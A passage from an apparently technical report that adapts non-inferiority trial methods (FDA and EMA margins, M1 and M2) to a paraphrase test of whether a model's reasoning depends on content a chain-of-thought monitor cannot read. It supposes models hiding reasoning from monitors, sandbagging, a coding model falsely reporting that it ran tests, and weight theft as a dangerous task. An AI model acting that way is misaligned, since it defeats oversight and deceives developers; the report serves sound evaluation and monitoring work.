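The calculation above uses the fixed-margin method, in which researchers reduce the results of the past trials to a single number before the new trial starts. The FDA also calls it the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% confidence interval for the past trials and another for the new one.

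The synthesis method skips the margin and estimates directly how the new drug would have compared with a placebo. Ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of warfarin, and warfarin had 0.361 times the risk of placebo, so ximelagatran should have about 1.39 × 0.361 = 0.50 times the risk of placebo. Researchers then calculate how uncertain this estimate is from the standard errors, which measure how much each result would vary from one sample to another. The fixed-margin method is equivalent to the same calculation with a larger standard error:

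> synthesis: √(past standard error² + new standard error²)
>
> fixed margin: past standard error + new standard error

The fixed-margin method adds the two standard errors, which amounts to assuming that chance distorted both sets of results in the same direction. In this example, the standard errors on the logarithmic scale are 0.154 for the past trials and 0.216 for the new one. They combine to 0.370 with the fixed-margin method and 0.265 with the synthesis method.

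This difference changes whether the trial shows that ximelagatran works at all. With the FDA's figures, the synthesis interval for ximelagatran against placebo runs from about 0.30 to 0.84. Because this interval excludes 1, the synthesis method would show that the drug works, while the fixed-margin method does not. Under both methods, the trial failed to show that the drug preserves half of warfarin's effect. The FDA's test for this required a score of −1.96 or lower, and the scores were −0.79 with synthesis and −0.62 with a fixed margin.

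Both methods assume that the old drug has the same effect in the new trial as in the past ones. If that is true, the synthesis method can give an answer with fewer patients. The FDA nevertheless recommends the fixed-margin method for M1, because its wider interval leaves room for the assumption to be slightly wrong. It accepts the synthesis method for M2, where a mistake is less serious. With the synthesis method, researchers specify the fraction of the old drug's effect to preserve, but they don't convert it into deaths or strokes before the trial, so doctors can't judge in advance whether patients would accept the loss.

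### Constancy and assay sensitivity

The assumption that the old drug works as well as it used to is called the constancy assumption. It can fail when other treatments improve. For example, trials showed that ACE inhibitors prevent deaths from heart failure, but patients now take other effective drugs too. The FDA says it doesn't know whether ACE inhibitors add as much to these newer combinations. The assumption can also fail for antibiotics, because bacteria can become resistant to them.

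A margin justified by past trials can be too wide for a new trial with different patients. Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues (2011), in *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials*, give the example of bacterial pneumonia. Antibiotics save many lives among elderly patients and those with bacteria in their blood, so past trials in these groups can justify a wide margin for deaths. But companies have typically recruited lower-risk patients, few of whom would die even without treatment. In such a trial, a useless antibiotic could easily fall within the margin.

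Fleming and colleagues also point out that the old drug's past results are likely to overstate its effect. Researchers usually choose the control because it did best in earlier trials, and the best result among many is probably due partly to chance. Fleming and colleagues recommend reducing the estimated effect to allow for such biases before deciding how much of it the new drug must preserve.

The FDA prefers specific adjustments over an automatic discount, such as lowering M1 if a drug works less well in women and the new trial includes more of them.

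A trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a given size if one exists. In a non-inferiority trial, this means a placebo group, if there had been one, would have done worse than the group on the old drug by at least M1. The 1985 regulations already required companies to assess whether their study could have detected a difference.

A carelessly run trial can lose assay sensitivity even when the old drug is effective. Suppose that 70% of patients recover on the old drug, 50% on the new one and 30% with no treatment. If half the patients in each group never take their pills, recovery falls to 50% on the old drug and 40% on the new one. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 10, so the new drug might meet a 15-point margin. In a placebo trial, the company has a strong reason to prevent such carelessness because it makes an effective drug look weaker, but in a non-inferiority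 trial the company may benefit from it.

Even well-run trials of treatments for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often lack assay sensitivity, meaning they fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. The FDA therefore says non-inferiority trials of these treatments may be uninformative. The best solution is to add a placebo group where this is ethical. If the old drug beats the placebo by about as much as before, the trial could detect a real effect. A positive control could similarly show whether an AI test can detect a real effect.

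### Decline through successive comparisons

Once regulators approve a slightly worse drug, researchers may test the next one against it. Each new drug can then be a little worse than the last without any trial failing, a problem statisticians call biocreep.

Suppose the original drug cures 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo, and each new drug has to be within 10 points of its predecessor. If each one is 4 points worse than the last, the fifth replacement will be no better than a placebo. In a trial large enough to give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, a drug that is 4 points worse would pass about half the time, while one that is 10 points worse would pass only 2.5% of the time. A slow decline is therefore more likely than a sudden one.

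Fleming and colleagues warn that loose margins create a substantial risk of this kind of erosion, though they don't estimate how often it has happened. The FDA's procedure gives some protection if companies follow it. The active control must have a well-defined effect, preferably shown in placebo trials, and a drug that has only passed a non-inferiority trial lacks that evidence. Comparing each new drug with the original, or with the best treatment available, would prevent the losses from building up unnoticed.

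### The European draft of 2025

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace its 2005 guideline on choosing the margin and its 2000 document on switching between superiority and non-inferiority. The consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and EMA still listed the guideline as a draft in August. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists it as an ongoing project but gives no completion date.

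The draft separates two claims a company might make. The first, which the EMA calls absolute efficacy, is that the new drug works better than a placebo would have. The second, relative efficacy, is that the new drug isn't worse than the old one by more than patients can accept. The protocol must explain how the margin supports whichever claim the company makes.

The company can rely mainly on statistics to set a margin for absolute efficacy. It should normally preserve a fraction of the old drug's effect in case the constancy assumption is wrong. In the EMA's example, the interval for the old drug's benefit over placebo runs from 10 to 16 points, and a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of the lower end, 10. The synthesis method may be acceptable for absolute efficacy if the company justifies it well enough.

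For relative efficacy, the company needs a clinical reason for the margin, and preserving a fraction of the old drug's effect doesn't count as one. If that effect is very large, losing even a small fraction of it could be serious. This objection seems to apply to one of the FDA's own examples. The FDA considers a margin of about 10 percentage points in the death rate appropriate for bacterial pneumonia. It bases this on studies from the 1920s to the 1960s, in which 31–82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5–17% of those on antibiotics. The margin is small compared with the benefit of antibiotics, but if 5% of patients die on the old drug, it would allow about 15% to die on the new one.

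The EMA is also stricter than the FDA about reasons for widening a margin. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug is safer or has some other important advantage. The EMA wants the company to prove the advantage in the trial, and won't accept an assumed advantage as grounds for a wider margin when the trial is planned. The FDA says preserving 50% is typical partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. The EMA says that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out a meaningful loss, the company should admit this instead of choosing a margin it can meet.

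Other parts of the draft are meant to stop companies from adjusting the test to suit the result. Under the draft, companies should specify in the protocol how they will assess assay sensitivity. The EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial, because it is hard to show that the data didn't influence the choice. For the same reason, it will rarely let a company turn a failed attempt to show superiority into a non-inferiority trial.

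### Is M2 a judgement or a calculation?

The formula that produces a margin of 1.378 includes a human choice to preserve half of the old drug's effect. EFSPI called this choice subjective in its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, written in response to the 2010 draft, and predicted that companies would arrive at different values of M2 because they would consult different advisers. The FDA kept its definition in the final version, although a central complaint from industry was that the draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

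A margin set at half of a drug's effect depends on how the effect is halved. For ximelagatran, the FDA halved warfarin's effect on a logarithmic scale and got a margin of 1.378. Halving warfarin's 47% risk reduction directly would have given 1.449. The FDA used the direct method for the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase and got 1.14, where the logarithmic method would have given 1.13. The choice of method didn't affect the result in either case, but a drug with an upper confidence limit of 1.42 against warfarin would fail under the logarithmic method and pass under the direct one.

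The FDA says regulators should treat M2 as a clinical judgement. A trial that fails to rule out a loss of M1 provides no assurance that the drug works, so the FDA applies that margin strictly. If a trial narrowly misses M2, for example by ruling out a loss of 52% instead of 50%, the FDA may still accept the drug.

Some leniency is reasonable for a near miss, but the FDA has gone further. It wanted Xeloda, a drug for bowel cancer, to preserve at least half of the survival benefit of an existing treatment. One trial showed that Xeloda lost no more than 39% of the benefit. After the other trial missed the target, the FDA calculated that it showed a loss of no more than 90%. The FDA's guidance describes this as a relaxation of the criterion when two trials are available. There were good reasons to trust Xeloda, since it was chemically similar to part of the existing treatment and shrank tumours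 more often, and the FDA had probably underestimated the existing treatment's effect. But a margin gives much less protection if the regulator can respond to a failure by working out which margin the drug would have met.

### Does a new drug have to preserve anything?

EFSPI's more fundamental objection is that M2 creates a double standard. A company that tests its drug against a placebo only has to show that the drug works, but a company that tests the same drug against an existing treatment also has to show that it keeps much of that treatment's effect. EFSPI argues that any such requirement should depend on whether an effective treatment exists, not on which kind of trial the company runs.

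Fleming and colleagues, two of whom worked at the FDA, reply that losing the benefit of an effective treatment harms patients. Among pneumonia patients over 50 without bacteria in their blood, antibiotics cut the death rate from 50% to 16%. A new drug with a third of that benefit would work better than a placebo, but about 39% of patients would die. The FDA adds that researchers use non-inferiority trials mainly because it would be unethical to deny patients the old drug's benefit, and that approving a drug without most of that benefit would largely deny it to them too. It also cites a 1995 US government policy that new treatments for life-threatening diseases must be as effective as approved ones.

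The reply is convincing for deadly diseases. For milder conditions, EFSPI has a point, and Fleming and colleagues accept that the requirement may not apply when a placebo group would be ethical or when the old drug doesn't prevent death or irreversible harm.

### Is M1 needed?

Statisticians also disagree about M1. EFSPI calls it a "nuisance parameter", a quantity that is needed for the calculation but is not itself of interest. Researchers want to know whether the new drug is better than a placebo, and EFSPI argues that they should test this directly with the synthesis method. EFSPI also considers the FDA inconsistent because it would accept the synthesis method for M2 but not for M1.

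The EMA concedes part of this argument. The fixed-margin method limits the chance of wrongly finding that the new drug is within the margin, which differs from the chance of wrongly finding that it beats a placebo. The method's extra caution also depends on the standard error in the new trial, so nobody knows exactly how much protection it will give until the trial is over. The EMA therefore wants companies to preserve a fraction of the effect whichever method they use.

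The FDA defends M1 as practical because it gives doctors a number they can understand and question before the trial, and researchers can use the margin to plan how many patients they need. I think the FDA's position is stronger when the main danger is that someone will choose the standard after seeing the result. EFSPI is right that the synthesis method addresses the question more directly, but it offers no better protection if the old drug's effect has changed.

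### Margins without reasons

Many researchers don't give reasons for their margins. Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010), in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewed 232 drug trials and found that 97.8% reported a margin, but only 45.7% reported how the researchers had chosen it. *Non-inferiority trials: are they inferior?* found similar results in 168 articles from major medical journals, where 98% gave a margin and 45% justified it. The most common justification was clinical, and often vague. Only 8% based the margin on preserving part of the old drug's effect in past trials, which is the method central to the FDA's guidance.

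Some trials justify the margin in their protocol but not in the published article. The reviewers could also check the protocols for 61 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 36% of these made no attempt at justification. When the reviewers used the articles alone, the share was 54% across all 168. Reporting has improved a little. *Non-Inferiority Trials: A Systematic Review on Methodological Quality and Reporting Standards*, a later review, found a justification in about half of trials, up from 30–45% in earlier reviews.

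Fleming and colleagues say that when a margin is far too wide, the sponsor has often chosen it knowingly, because a wider margin allows a smaller trial and gives it a better chance of success.

Public registration ought to make it harder to choose a margin after seeing the data, but few researchers register one. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the main US trial registry. Only 3.0% of non-inferiority trials completed between 2010 and 2015 had reported their margin at registration, rising to just 9.2% among those first posted in 2022 and 2023. For the rest, readers can't use the registration to check that the researchers chose the margin before they saw the data.

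## Deriving a margin for a reliance test

The paraphrase test has the same structure as a non-inferiority trial. The original reasoning corresponds to the established drug, answering with no reasoning to the placebo, and the paraphrased reasoning to the new drug. The evaluator wants to know how much of the original's benefit the paraphrase keeps. This mapping is the report's own, not an established method, so readers should judge it by whether the margins it gives make sense.

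| Drug trial | Reliance test | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Established drug | Original reasoning | 80% |
| Placebo | No reasoning | 30% |
| New drug | Paraphrased reasoning | 78% |
| Established drug's benefit | Reliance gap | 50 points |
| New drug's shortfall | Paraphrase drop | 2 points |

AI evaluators have a large advantage over medical researchers because they can include a control condition in every test. Wangge and colleagues found that few non-inferiority drug trials included a placebo group, probably because it would have been unethical in most of them. Without one, researchers have to rely on the constancy assumption, which *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) lists among the three things they must consider in any such trial. Having a model answer without reasoning harms no one, so an evaluator can run that condition each time with the same model and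 questions, and never has to assume that last year's reliance gap still applies.

### Trials with three groups

Some drug trials do include all three groups. Researchers use them for conditions such as asthma and depression, where a placebo can be ethical and the established drug's effect varies a lot. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, set out the method for outcomes with two possible values, such as recovered or not. The margin is a fraction of the established drug's benefit in the same trial, generally a half or a third, and the success rates must fall in this order:

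> placebo < established drug − margin < new drug

If 90% of the benefit of reasoning has to survive paraphrasing, the margin is 10% of the reliance gap, and the right-hand side of the rule gives a minimum score:

> required accuracy = (0.9 × accuracy with original reasoning) + (0.1 × accuracy without reasoning) = 72% + 3% = 75%

The paraphrase score of 78% is above this line, though whether the model passes also depends on the uncertainty in all three scores.

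The left-hand side of the rule matters when the evaluator uses a fixed margin instead of a fraction. Suppose the margin is 5 points and reasoning adds only 4 points to the score. A paraphrase could then remove the entire gain from reasoning, and the drop in score would still be within the margin.

*Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design* (Scharpenberg and Brannath, 2023) addresses a related problem in drug trials. If the established drug does nothing in a trial, showing that a new drug is non-inferior to it is "both easy and worthless". The standard design therefore requires researchers to show that the new drug beats the placebo before they compare it with the established drug. The paper adds a fallback for trials where the established drug does nothing, which requires the new drug to beat the placebo by a set share of the established drug's past effect. Evaluators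 don't need this fallback, because if reasoning doesn't help on one set of questions, they can use another.

### M1 and M2 in the running example

The reliance gap of 50 points comes from 1,000 questions, so it has some sampling error. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 1.92 points:

> standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0192
>
> 95% interval = 50 ± (1.96 × 1.92) = 46.2 to 53.8 points

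M1, the benefit the evaluator can rely on, is the lower end of this interval. M2 is the part of that benefit the evaluator is willing to lose:

> M1 = 46.2 points
>
> M2 = 10% × 46.2 = 4.6 points

With this margin, paraphrasing could lower accuracy from 80% to about 75.4% before the evaluator treated the drop as material.

The interval is probably a little too wide, because the same questions appear in both conditions and a model that can answer a question without reasoning can usually answer it with reasoning too. But it could be too narrow if some of the questions are related. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) warns against counting related observations as independent. If the 1,000 questions are 100 problems with ten variants each, the evaluator should calculate the interval from the 100 problems, which would usually lower both M1 and M2.

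The choice of 90% is a judgement. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) notes that drug trials often require only 50%. In the running example, requiring 50% would give a margin of 23.1 points. Within that margin, accuracy could fall to 57%, and nearly half of what the reasoning contributes could depend on features of the wording that no reader would notice.

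The reasons for this leniency in medicine don't carry over to reliance tests. A slightly weaker drug may be safer or easier to take, but nobody wants paraphrased reasoning for its own sake. Stricter margins also require many more patients, who cost far more than extra questions for a language model. In one of Scharpenberg and Brannath's calculations, cutting the margin from a half to a quarter of the established drug's effect raised the number of patients from 797 to 2,813.

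When a model without hidden reasoning does worse after its chain of thought is paraphrased, the main reason is that the paraphraser makes mistakes. An evaluator can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of paraphrases by hand. If the paraphraser garbles 4% of chains of thought, as in the earlier example, such a model would lose about 4% of the benefit. Requiring models to keep 90% of the benefit leaves room for those errors and a little more, while requiring 97% would fail a model because of the paraphraser's mistakes.

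M1 comes from data, so the evaluator needs some results before setting the margin. The simplest solution is to run the original and no-reasoning conditions first, on separate questions, and record M2 before running the paraphrases. This also deals with shifting baselines. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the 90% in advance and apply Tang and colleagues' rule to the three scores together. This uses the estimated gap of 50 points instead of its lower end, so it allows a drop of 5 points instead of 4.6, and it includes the uncertainty about the gap in the final test. The choice resembles the one between the fixed-margin and synthesis methods in medicine. Recording the margin first is better for most purposes, because colleagues can discuss the 4.6 points before anyone knows the result.

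The evaluator should also use the best score the model can reach without readable reasoning as the placebo, because a lower score would inflate the reliance gap and therefore the margin. If filler tokens raised the model's unaided score to 41%, M1 would shrink to 35.1 points and M2 to 3.5.

### When reasoning barely helps

Now suppose the questions are much harder, and the model scores 35% with reasoning and 30% without. The reliance gap is 5 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 9.1, so M1 is 0.9 points and M2 is 0.09. On 1,000 questions, each answer changes the score by 0.1 points, so a single extra mistake would exceed the margin and the test can't support any conclusion.

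More questions would help only to a limited extent. Even if the evaluator knew for certain that the benefit was 5 points, showing that 90% of it remained would require ruling out a loss of half a point.

If the paraphrase scored 34%, the 1-point drop would be a fifth of everything the reasoning contributed. Without this calculation, the test might look reassuring, because the drop would be half the one in the running example.

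One possible remedy is to set a minimum size for the margin. Chen and Pan (2026) did this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, the closest AI precedent for the mapping. They trained image generators partly on the models' own judgements of their images, and compared them with generators trained on an outside judge's score for every image. A third group had no outside scoring, like a placebo group. Their margin was the larger of half the outside judge's benefit over that third group and twice the standard error of the untrained model's score. They fixed this rule before comparing the methods, and the resulting margins ranged from 1.9 to 5.55 points.

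Chen and Pan included the minimum to avoid an implausibly tight margin when the judge's benefit is small. But on the hard questions, twice the standard error of the 30% score is 2.9 points, more than three times M1. If the true benefit of reasoning were 2 points, a paraphrase could remove all of it without exceeding the margin. A small benefit is therefore a reason to change the questions rather than loosen the margin.

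The best questions for a paraphrase test are ones the model usually gets right with reasoning and wrong without it. The evaluator should choose them using one set of runs, then measure the gap in accuracy with and without reasoning on new runs. Some questions will qualify by luck, so measuring the gap on the original runs would make it look larger than it is.

### From tolerable harm to a margin

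M2 limits how much of the benefit of reasoning can depend on something unreadable, but it takes no account of how much damage that could do. An evaluator can also start from the damage. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy by one point, then on about one task in 100 the model's success depended on something in the text that a reader couldn't see. If the same were true of harmful tasks, there would be one extra success per 100 attempts that a monitor reading the chain of thought might miss. This gives another way to set the margin:

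> harm-based margin = tolerable number of hidden successes ÷ expected number of attempts

Suppose a developer worries that a coding model will skip required tests and report that it ran them. The developer assumes, pessimistically, that the model will try this 2,000 times while in use. The developer could tolerate the chain-of-thought monitor missing 20 of these cases, because human reviewers would catch most of them later. The margin is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1 percentage point.

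For more serious harms, the margin can be too small to test. If the developer could tolerate only one hidden success in 100,000 attempts, the margin would be 0.001 points, and no benchmark of ordinary size could show that the drop was smaller than that. The developer should then say that the paraphrase test can't support its claim, and rely on other safeguards.

The tolerable number doesn't have to be a guess. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, study software that either acts on a model's decision or sends the case to a person. They show that, if the model's stated confidence is accurate, the software should act alone only when the chance of error is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The same reasoning gives a break-even rate for hidden successes:

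> break-even rate = cost of reviewing one attempt ÷ cost of one missed success

If a developer would accept up to 200 reviews to avoid one missed success, having people review every attempt becomes worthwhile once the hidden rate exceeds 0.5%. The developer could then set the margin at half a percentage point. This assumes that the reviewers would catch what the monitor missed, so a developer with less reliable reviewers should adjust the calculation.

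Doctors have justified a margin in a similar way. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors* describes a trial in which patients with two kinds of inflammatory arthritis try to reduce or stop their medicine. In an earlier study, about 60% of patients had managed this. The researchers chose a margin of 20 percentage points for the share of patients whose disease stays under control, so for every five patients who tried, at most one extra patient's disease would get out of control. They judged this acceptable because many more patients would benefit from fewer injections and a lower risk of side effects. Readers may disagree, but they can see what harm the researchers accepted in return for those benefits.

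The harm-based margin has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that a result on ordinary questions carries over to harmful tasks, which may be false if a model has learned to hide only certain kinds of reasoning. Second, the paraphrase drop is a net figure, so it can understate how many answers changed. A drop of 2 points on 1,000 questions could mean that 20 answers went from right to wrong, or that 50 did while 30 went from wrong to right. In the second case, up to 5% of the model's answers may have depended on the wording. The evaluator should count changes in both directions and compare them with the changes that occur when the model answers again from its original reasoning.

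### Using the stricter margin

In the running example, the benefit route gives a margin of 4.6 points and the harm route gives 1 point. The evaluator should use the smaller number, because each margin supports a claim that the developer needs.

With a margin of 4.6 points, the coding model could pass the test and still have about 92 hidden successes in 2,000 attempts, though the developer could tolerate only 20. The harm route can also be too lenient on its own. If the developer expected 50 attempts and could tolerate five hidden successes, the margin would be 10 points. A model could then pass even if a fifth of the benefit of its reasoning came from content nobody can read. The immediate harm might be tolerable, but the developer could no longer say that people can read the reasoning behind the answers. On the hard questions, where reasoning adds only 5 points, any paraphrase would pass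 with a 10-point margin.

One can reasonably object to always using the stricter margin. The expected number of attempts is partly a guess about how the model will behave, which the evaluation is supposed to help establish. If the guess is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the margin. A stricter margin also requires more questions and will produce more false alarms.

These drawbacks are acceptable if crossing the margin leads to an investigation instead of an automatic ban. Staff would then respond to a false alarm by spending some time reading paraphrases. Writing down the number of attempts also lets other people dispute it, and M2 limits the damage if the developer's guess was too low. If the developer can't run enough questions to test the stricter margin, it can still report that it ruled out a drop of 4.6 points, as long as it adds that it couldn't rule out a drop of 1 point.

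### A ceiling for unaided ability

The mapping doesn't hold when the evaluator removes the reasoning altogether, because the reassuring result is then that the model can no longer do the task, rather than that accuracy hardly changes, as with a paraphrase. Non-inferiority is therefore the wrong standard. A large reliance gap isn't enough either, because Schulz's safety case depends on the model's score without reasoning. The evaluator needs a ceiling, the highest success rate without reasoning that the developer will accept on a particular dangerous task.

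The ceiling depends on how the task could cause harm. Suppose the developer will accept a 1% chance that a harmful plan succeeds without readable reasoning, and that the plan fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent and equally hard, then:

> ceiling for each step = (acceptable chance for the whole plan)^(1 ÷ number of steps)

This gives a ceiling of 1% for a plan with one step, 10% for two steps and about 40% for five. The ceiling should be lower if the model can fail without anyone noticing, since it could then try again.

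Brom and Weigang give a formula for the number of attempts an evaluator needs. They use it to find how many correct answers in a row would support a promise of high accuracy, but it works equally well for failures. If the evaluator starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and the model fails every time, 58 failures are enough to be 95% sure that the success rate is below 5%. A ceiling of 1% takes 298 failures, and a ceiling of 0.5% takes 597. If the model succeeds even once, the evaluator needs more attempts. The attempts should also cover different versions of the task, because 298 failures on one badly worded prompt would show very little.

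Schulz describes how an evaluator can overestimate or underestimate the unaided success rate. Blocking only the section where the model normally reasons can produce an overestimate, since the model may do its working in the reply instead. Leaving out filler tokens or missing deliberate underperformance produces an underestimate. Underestimating is more dangerous because it makes the model look safely below the ceiling and widens the reliance gap, which loosens the margin for the paraphrase test.

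Schulz adds that a safety case only has to show that the model can't do the dangerous task through silent reasoning, not that it never reasons silently. A ceiling fits this requirement well, because a model could routinely do arithmetic silently and still stay below a 1% ceiling for stealing its own weights.

### Other ways to choose a margin

The psychologist Daniël Lakens advises researchers to start from the smallest effect size of interest, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. M2 and the harm-based margin are both attempts to find that difference. Some researchers use general rules instead. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two audio systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. It defended this margin as stricter than the common rule that a difference matters once it reaches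 half a standard deviation, or 0.44 points in that study. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, half a standard deviation is 20 percentage points. Almost nobody would call a paraphrase drop of that size immaterial, so being stricter than the rule is a weak defence of a margin.

A developer can also ask experts, ideally the people who will act on the result. Each should say separately, before the test, how large a drop would make them delay a release. Since the format of a number affects people's answers, the developer should also show them each drop as a number of extra wrong answers and as a share of the benefit lost. If their answers range from 1 point to 10, they disagree about what counts as a material drop, and the developer should settle that before testing.

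Expert advice on a margin is much less useful once the results are known. *PRISM* (2026), a study of attempts to control language models by altering their internal activity, tested a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested after the main outcomes were known. The paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory and says that nobody had established that 7 points was negligible.

Many AI researchers take the margin from the noise in their measurements. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) used a margin of 2 points, close to the average spread between the best and worst of three training runs, though the researchers checked this only after fixing the margin. *Operon-S1* (2026), a study of software that guides biomedical AI agents, calculated a margin for each benchmark from the variation between runs. With five runs, the margin is 1.25 times the standard deviation.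 The study gave no verdict on benchmarks with only one run.

Noise shows how small an effect a test can detect, but the smallest effect that matters may be very different. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the *Operon-S1* rule gives a margin of 1.25 points. If they vary by 4 points, the margin is 5, so a noisier test gets a more lenient standard. Noise works better as a baseline. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested whether a patient's style of speech changes a model's output. It measured how much the outputs differed between styles, subtracted how much they differed when the model saw the same style again, and compared the result with a margin of 0.05 on a similarity scale. An evaluator could treat paraphrases the same way.

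Brom and Weigang write that their margin of 2 points is "set by the resolution of the measurement, not by a cost", since it is about the smallest margin that 2,000 questions can support. They add that anyone whose errors would have worse consequences should use a smaller one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) also used 2 points, on 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. A second test had only 77 questions, too few for that margin, so the researchers made no claim of equivalence there. This was better than widening the margin until the smaller test could meet it.

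Others borrow a margin from another field. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends its 2-point margin by comparing it with those used in clinical trials, including 8 points in a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia and 12 in a trial of HIV drugs. But those margins depended on what the drugs do and what happens to patients when the drugs fail, so they don't show how large a difference matters in a detection system.

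Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points in *NOLLI* to test whether models solve puzzles equally well in English and Korean. They chose it to match the tolerance they had allowed when setting the puzzles' difficulty. This makes the margin consistent with the rest of the benchmark, but it is very loose for weak models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 20.6% in English, so its score could have nearly halved in Korean and stayed within the margin. The actual difference was 1.7 points.

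Some margins seem to be just round numbers. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested whether a model keeps its accuracy when another model argues against its answers. They fixed a margin of 5 points before the runs, because a margin chosen afterwards could decide the outcome, but gave no reason for choosing 5. The interval for their trained model ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1, and the untrained model's from a loss of 28.8 points to a loss of 13.5, so any margin between 1.5 and 28.8 points would have given the same two verdicts.

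The choice of margin matters more when results are close. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs using three margins for their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with 0.03. Reporting several margins shows this well, but a developer still has to say beforehand which one it will use for its decision.

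A margin can also be too large for the question even when the researchers have a reason for it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, wanted to show that extra training on reasoning of the ideal length barely improves models on certain puzzles. They took a rival theory to predict a gain of at least 5 points, based on an average gain of 5.7 points in another of their experiments. They also used 5 points as the margin for calling the gain negligible. A gain of 4.9 points would therefore have counted as negligible, although it is just below the minimum they took the rival theory to predict. The actual gain was 0.9 points, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An evaluator who used M1 as the margin for a paraphrase test would make the same mistake, because the model could lose nearly all the benefit of its reasoning and still pass.

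*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support instead of choosing one, so readers can compare that figure with whatever difference they consider important. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same but warns that such figures only rule out larger effects. They don't show equivalence, because nobody has said that the remaining difference is too small to matter. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the figure is worth publishing alongside a margin but can't replace one. If the data rule out only drops larger than 6 points, someone still needs to have decided beforehand whether a 6-point drop is too large.

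## The decision rule and the number of items needed

To turn a margin into a verdict, the evaluator compares it with the whole confidence interval for the paraphrase drop.

| 95% interval for the drop | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely below the margin | Reassuring |
| Entirely above the margin | Alarming |
| Includes the margin | Inconclusive |

In the running example the margin is 4.6 points, which lets paraphrasing remove a tenth of the benefit of reasoning. If the evaluator treats the scores of 80% and 78% as separate samples, the result is inconclusive:

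> standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 1,000) = 1.82 points
>
> 95% interval = 2 ± (1.96 × 1.82) = −1.6 to 5.6 points

But the model answered the same 1,000 questions both times. Suppose that after paraphrasing it lost 50 answers it had got right and gained 30 it had got wrong. These 80 questions are called discordant pairs. The other 920 came out the same way twice, and a paired analysis takes advantage of this agreement:

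> drop = (lost − gained) ÷ questions = (50 − 30) ÷ 1,000 = 2 points
>
> standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ questions) ÷ questions = √79.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.89 points
>
> 95% interval = 2 ± (1.96 × 0.89) = 0.3 to 3.7 points

The whole interval is now below 4.6 points, so the result is reassuring against that margin, but it is still inconclusive against the 1-point margin that came from counting tolerable harms. If the model had lost 20 answers and gained none, the drop would again be 2 points, but the interval would run from 1.1 to 2.9 and the result would be alarming against the 1-point margin.

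The formula fails when very few answers change. If none of 100 answers changes, it gives a standard error of zero, although the true share of lost answers could be as high as 3.6%. Exact or score-based methods, which most statistics software includes, avoid this problem.

A non-inferiority test checks only for a drop in score. To show that two conditions are equivalent, an evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one against a drop as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain. A large gain after paraphrasing matters because it suggests that the paraphraser is solving the problems itself. Brom and Weigang give the usual conventions, which require the 95% interval to lie below the margin for non-inferiority and the 90% interval to lie between the two margins for equivalence. In the running example, the 90% interval is 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the scores are equivalent within 4.6 points.

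The evaluator should set the confidence level along with the margin. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) reviewed 163 non-inferiority trials and found that about a third used a looser standard than the 95% confidence interval. Applying the 95% interval changed the interpretation of five comparisons, each time to the new treatment's disadvantage.

### Real drops within the margin

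The paired interval in the running example excludes zero, so paraphrasing probably lowers this model's accuracy, though by less than the margin. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in four of their models, whose English and Korean scores differed significantly but by no more than 4.8 points, inside the 10-point margin.

Aberegg and colleagues think this way of classifying results hides cases where the new treatment did worse. They applied the CONSORT scheme to 182 comparisons and classed 79% of the new treatments as non-inferior or better, 19% as inconclusive and 2% as inferior. In 18 comparisons, the new treatment did significantly worse but was not classed as inferior. One trial compared antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, and the failure rate was 27 percentage points higher with antibiotics. The interval ran from about 21 to 33 points and the margin was 24, so the result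 is inconclusive under the scheme, although surgery clearly worked better.

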